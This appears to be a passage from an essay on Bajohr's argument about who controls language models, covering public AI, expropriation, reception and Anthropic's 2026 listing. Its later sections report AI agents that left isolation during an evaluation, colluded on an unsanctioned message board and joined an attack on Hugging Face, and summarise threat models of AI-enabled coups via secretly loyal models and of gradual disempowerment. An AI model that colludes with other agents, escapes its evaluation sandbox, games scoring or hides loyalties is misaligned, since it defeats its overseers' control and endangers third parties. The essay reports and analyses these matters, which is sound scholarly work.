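*Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), replies that comparing Apertus with ChatGPT misses the point. Students learn to build modern AI by working on Apertus, and companies can adapt it to their own data, as they might build a car around an engine. This is a fair defence of a research project, but it concedes a lot to Bajohr, because a model used for translation doesn't change where citizens go with a political question. For that, Apertus would have to be built into something they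 already use, such as a public broadcaster's website or the page where a city explains its ballot.

Low use may also keep quality low. A company with a popular chatbot learns from its users which answers fail, whereas the Apertus team had to find a partner for this. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the team announced a cooperation with Proton in September 2026. Proton will give the researchers feedback volunteered by users of its AI assistant, Lumo. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* also lists insufficient funding, uncompetitive pay and fragmented markets as obstacles. Its title refers to the aircraft maker that several European governments backed together, and pooling money in this way might close part of the gap.

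Schneier and Sanders accept that a public model might be worse and slower to improve, though they doubt this is inevitable. They think wider access would make up for these drawbacks. Their argument works for small businesses that need a cheap model to build on, but less well for political opinion, because a public model that hardly anyone uses would leave the private companies' influence almost intact.

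### When the state is the owner

Expropriation would avoid the problem of attracting users, because the state would take over models that people already use. A parliament would pass a law transferring the company to public ownership, with compensation, and the new management would control the post-training guidelines. Article 15 of the German constitution allows parliament to transfer land, natural resources and "means of production" to public ownership, with compensation, but nobody has tested whether a language model would qualify.

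Nationalising any leading company would be enormously expensive, and its engineers could resign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also American, so a German parliament could seize little more than their local offices. If the United States nationalised them instead, German users would be getting answers from a model owned by a foreign government, and Bajohr's complaint that nobody can hold the owner to account would still apply to them.

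Even in the United States, a government that owns a model gains the same influence over opinion that Bajohr fears in private hands, and it has an obvious interest in how people vote. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS, 2026) writes that countries as well as corporations are racing for a technology that can be used to control entire societies. The danger is already real in authoritarian states. *Authoritarian AI*, a German research project at bidt, is studying how developers in Russia build language models under strict oversight and censorship. Schneier and Sanders note that China's leading technology companies are private in name but widely regarded as an extension of the state. A government may therefore not need to own a model to direct it.

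Schneier and Sanders concede that the US government is not fully transparent and does not faithfully reflect the public interest. They still consider public AI less risky than leaving AI entirely to companies they distrust. That comparison depends on who governs, though, and a public model would still exist after the government that founded it left office.

A better safeguard is to separate ownership from control of content, as democracies try to do with public broadcasters. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state may hold at most a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of the broadcaster ZDF. A public model could have a similar board, and published training data and code would help outsiders notice interference. But the more independent the board, the less control voters have over the model. "Public control" would mean that citizens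 can inspect the rules and no party can rewrite them alone. That is probably safer, though it gives the public less control than the phrase suggests.

Competition limits how much any one owner of language models can influence public opinion. A public option would add a competitor, while expropriating all the leading companies would put their models under one owner. If the safeguards failed, the government could slant nearly every answer people read about its own policies, and they would have little to compare those answers with except a foreign chatbot or an open-weight model on a computer at home.

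## How was the essay received, and where does it stand in the debate on AI and power?

Few people have responded to Bajohr's essay in print, and nobody appears to have published a full rebuttal. The two clearest responses came in spring 2023, from readers who agreed with the essay. Many writers have since begun to worry about who controls AI, but they disagree about where its power lies, and some would not start their analysis with language.

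### The first readers

Jack Clark's agreement is notable because he co-founded Anthropic, one of the few companies able to build such models. He introduced the essay in *Import AI 325* under a headline describing AI development by companies alone as a danger for democracy. He added that language models encode "the normative intentions of their creators" and magnify them. He expected the models to start shaping the wider culture, much as social media had spread visual trends and patterns of argument. He quoted Bajohr's sentence on public control but not the next one, on expropriation.

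A month earlier Clark, in *Import AI 321*, had described GPT-4 as political power of a more material kind. He compared the model, a "vastly capable knowledge worker" controlled by one private company, to an oil refinery run by one of the early oil giants. He expected a political backlash like the one that produced antitrust law. The same issue covers a proposal by James Phillips, a former adviser to the British prime minister, for a national AI supercomputer and an elite public research laboratory. Phillips estimated that one Californian company was training a single model with at least 25 times the computing capacity of the whole British state. Clark was perplexed that governments were standing by. He also warned that when private groups have acquired hard power in the past, the result has tended to be either messy revolutions or a wild overreaction by the state. Expropriating a leading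 AI company might well count as such an overreaction.

Tim Boucher found the essay through Clark's newsletter and focused on its ending. He read it alongside Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* article and OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". He thought OpenAI had already broken that promise because it controlled its own technology and, indirectly, whatever other firms built on it. Bajohr had kept expropriation as a last resort, but Boucher could see the case for socializing any model that became "really good", and he raised the idea of a citizens' assembly peacefully occupying OpenAI. He thought the matter was urgent because an entrenched service would be hard to refuse and governments might come to depend on privately owned AI. This argument about dependence would hold even if the models had no political slant.

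Michael Seemann reached a similar position on his own in a German-language talk, which dates from the day before Clark's newsletter and does not cite Bajohr. Seemann had coined *Graphnahme* for the way companies gain control over human interactions by mapping them into their own technical systems, and he argued that ChatGPT now extended this to language. He predicted open political fights over training data and safety rules, covert attempts by political groups to manipulate models, and only modest success for openly partisan models. He gives outsiders a larger role than Bajohr does, who describes a few firms choosing the social vision.

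*Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language* (2024) draws on Hannah Arendt, in whom Bajohr is also interested. It uses her distinction between speech and language to argue that the models cause political "de-skilling". If citizens lose the ability to speak for themselves in politics because a machine does it for them, changing the machine's owner will not restore it. Bajohr's remedy does not address this problem, and a popular public model might even make it worse.

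### Power through culture

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues agree with Bajohr that language models are political because of the human text inside them. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a great deal of information about production into one usable number, and a model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

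Farrell and colleagues give a mainly economic account of ownership. Writers have always needed publishers and other distributors, and distributors have needed writers, but writers want to be paid well for their text and distributors want to get it cheaply. Centralized ownership of the models strengthens the distributors, who may keep the gains from efficiency at other people's expense. An owner could do this without holding any opinion on political questions such as rent caps. Farrell and colleagues also point out that institutions came to limit the harm done by earlier technologies, such as libel law and peer review for print and securities regulators for markets. People inside and outside those industries had to work for a long time to establish them. This history favours regulation over expropriation.

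Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop the theory in *AI as Social Technology*. A statistical model trained to do well on average gives up some accuracy in rare cases to do better in common ones, so it may serve small or poorly documented groups badly, often without any sign of it. A tenant in a large city is more likely to get a useful answer than one whose local housing law is barely documented online. This harm comes from averaging, as in Bajohr's "Last Model" scenario, and can occur without anyone at the company choosing it.

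In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, media scholar Zuckerman (2025) applies Gramsci's idea of cultural hegemony to this averaging. He argues that models preserve the outlook of the people who wrote much of the early internet's text, many of them Western, educated and fairly rich, and he includes himself in that group. His blog supplied about 400,000 of the words and word fragments in C4, a widely used training set, making it the 42,458th largest source. Like Bajohr, he expects that outlook to become more fixed as models train on one another's text.

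Zuckerman grants that owners have immense power to shape how people see the world, but he thinks they find it surprisingly hard to change a model's underlying values. He gives the example of Elon Musk, whom Grok's answers listed among the most significant sources of misinformation on X when users asked who spread the most. According to Zuckerman, Musk's programmers dealt with unwelcome answers by rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions, a clumsy method. In May 2025, users noticed that Grok's replies to unrelated questions had begun to mention "white genocide" in South Africa.

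This is a real problem for Bajohr's third premise, but Zuckerman overstates it. He assumes that Musk's engineers also tried to retrain the model and failed, but he gives no inside evidence that they tried or that they failed. Waight and colleagues changed a small model's answers about China by retraining it. Replacing a model's whole outlook may be very hard even if changing its answers on one subject is fairly easy, and an owner with an interest in a particular vote only needs to change the answers on that subject.

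Zuckerman proposes that communities build models from their own language and values. He describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which recruited 2,500 speakers to record 300 hours of te reo Māori in ten days. It used the recordings to train a transcription system that is 92% accurate. Zuckerman concedes that the collection is probably too small to train a large language model, so the example is better evidence for community control of speech technology than of chatbots.

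All these writers give culture a large role in politics. *AI and Democratic Publics* suggests caution, since deliberation is only one part of a healthy democracy. It cites the citizens' assemblies convened under Emmanuel Macron in France, which did not resolve public discontent. Even if the public had perfect control over deliberation, that would not determine who organizes, who votes and who carries out the result.

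### Power without persuasion

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, have described ways to take power that involve no persuasion. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that usurpers have always needed other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do the work of those people, a small group could seize power without their consent.

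Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey him. Someone inside a company could give its models a secret loyalty, and governments and armies could then adopt them without knowing. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or attack computer networks. None of these depends on what citizens think about political questions such as a rent cap. Their proposed defences include rules against AI helping with a coup, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems so that no single group has an advantage.

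In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence to AI without anyone plotting to seize power. They claim that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these functions, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' wages, and therefore less on their goodwill. Bajohr's argument fits within this theory because Kulveit and colleagues count culture among the systems at risk, but he describes only one of the ways in which people could lose influence.

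Bajohr's mechanism has more experimental support than the one in the two safety papers. Researchers have measured language models changing opinions, if modestly, whereas nobody has carried out a coup with an AI workforce. Both papers rely on forecasts about systems more capable than those of early 2025. But the power they describe would be much greater. A ruler who no longer needs soldiers or taxpayers may not have to hold elections, while a company that shifts opinion by a few points can still fail to get the result it wants. Clark's two newsletters cover both kinds of power. He wrote about GPT-4 as a worker in the first, and a month later Bajohr's essay prompted him to write about values in the second.

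The writers also differ on whom to fear. Bajohr worries about private firms. Philipp Theisohn, a literary scholar in Zurich, says in the interview *Mit KI füttern wir eine kleine Kaste* that AI feeds a small caste with little interest in democracy, and he is alarmed by the merging of government power with the big technology companies. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) is concerned with governments, which can impose requirements on what a model may produce. It cites research by Pan and Xu, who found that models developed in China refuse politically sensitive requests substantially more often than other models. Refusals also shape political debate, but experiments on persuasive answers don't measure that effect.

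Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, add that generating text in any rhetorical style now costs little, so many people who own no model can use it to manipulate others. Davidson and colleagues would be wary of both company executives and heads of state, so in their view transferring all leading models to the government could increase the risk. Kulveit and colleagues fear a process that no one directs, which may leave nobody to expropriate.

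### Is misaligned AI a distraction?

Bajohr was not alone in playing down the danger of malicious computers. Humanistische Union's *ChatGPT und algorithmischer Kolonialismus* treats the question of whether AI will defeat humanity as a film cliché that the debate has left behind, and asks which values people should give AI. Roberto Simanowski, whose book Filk reviews in *Die Sprachmaschine als kulturstiftendes Medium* (2026), rejects both the idea that AI is a mere tool and the scenarios of an autonomous superintelligence. Farrell and colleagues go furthest, holding that talk of superintelligent agents misdescribes language models and "actively distracts" from real problems. They allow that future systems might be more like agents, but in March 2025 they wrote that making the existing designs larger would not produce such systems, and that language models were no more agents than library card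 catalogues.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident shows that a company can own a model and still fail to control it. It is poor evidence that machines want to overthrow anyone, because the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored.

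Safety researchers can use this against Bajohr's title, which assumes that someone controls the models. If the owner doesn't control them, it matters less who the owner is. A government that had expropriated OpenAI in June 2026 would have owned the same agents in July. Davidson and colleagues give another reason to treat the two dangers together. A model with a secret loyalty hides its aims from most of its users, whether those aims came from a person or from a fault in training. An audit that can find one kind of hidden aim may help find the other.

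Bajohr could fairly answer that the Hugging Face attack happened during a private company's own test, and that the company decided how carefully to run it. Public oversight might have required better isolation. He was also writing in April 2023 about programs "like ChatGPT", which mostly answered questions at the time. His contrast was reasonable for those products, but it holds up poorly now as a general statement about language models.

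Scholars in his own field have begun to change their minds too. Naked Punch's 2026 essay *AI and Constitutive Power* criticizes the humanities for leaving AI safety to engineers. It uses Walter Benjamin's writing on law and violence to argue that a constitution cannot justify its own founding. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a written "constitution", and the essay concludes that nothing in such a document could stop a sufficiently capable model from revolting against it. The argument is a good reason not to trust a text to guarantee obedience, but we can't tell from it how likely a revolt is.

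The charge of distraction also does not fit Bajohr's first readers well, since neither Clark nor Boucher saw a need to choose between his essay and Hogarth's warning about "God-like AI". Clark put the warning directly after the essay in his newsletter, and Boucher quoted the two together.

### Whom the companies answer to in 2026

When Bajohr wrote that AI companies were "accountable to no one but their shareholders", Anthropic's shareholders were private investors and employees. On 19 November 2026 the company sold about 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. American securities law now requires the company to publish audited accounts and disclose important risks, but these rules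 exist for investors and do not require it to explain to voters how Claude handles a contested ballot proposal.

Anthropic's structure is supposed to give weight to other interests, but the public gains little from it. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. In 2023 the company also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can in time choose a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, and under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

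Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, distrusts any overseer that a company creates for itself. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that rules on disputed content and received more than $200 million in funding. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Anthropic's trust has more formal power because it can appoint company directors, which the Oversight Board could not do, but its powers also come from the company it oversees.

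Stanger also criticizes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its most capable model from general release and offer it to about 50 vetted partners. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one firm made the decision alone, without public deliberation. She also objects to the government's response, a voluntary arrangement for early access to new models with a classified testing process. She proposes, among other remedies, a right for users to take their accumulated history with a chatbot to a competitor, as they can take a phone number to a new carrier. Without that right, a user who dislikes a model's politics can leave, but loses months of conversations and corrections.

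The day before Anthropic's listing, a public statement called it "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). Its signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers, at the Center for AI Safety, also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The offering went ahead, and the shares rose 17% on the first day. Critics could damage Anthropic's reputation, but they could not force it to restore the commitments.

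Courts have more power. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A state can therefore try to hold an AI company responsible for a break-in, but the tenant who receives a one-sided answer about the rent cap, in which every sentence is true, would struggle to find a law the company had broken.
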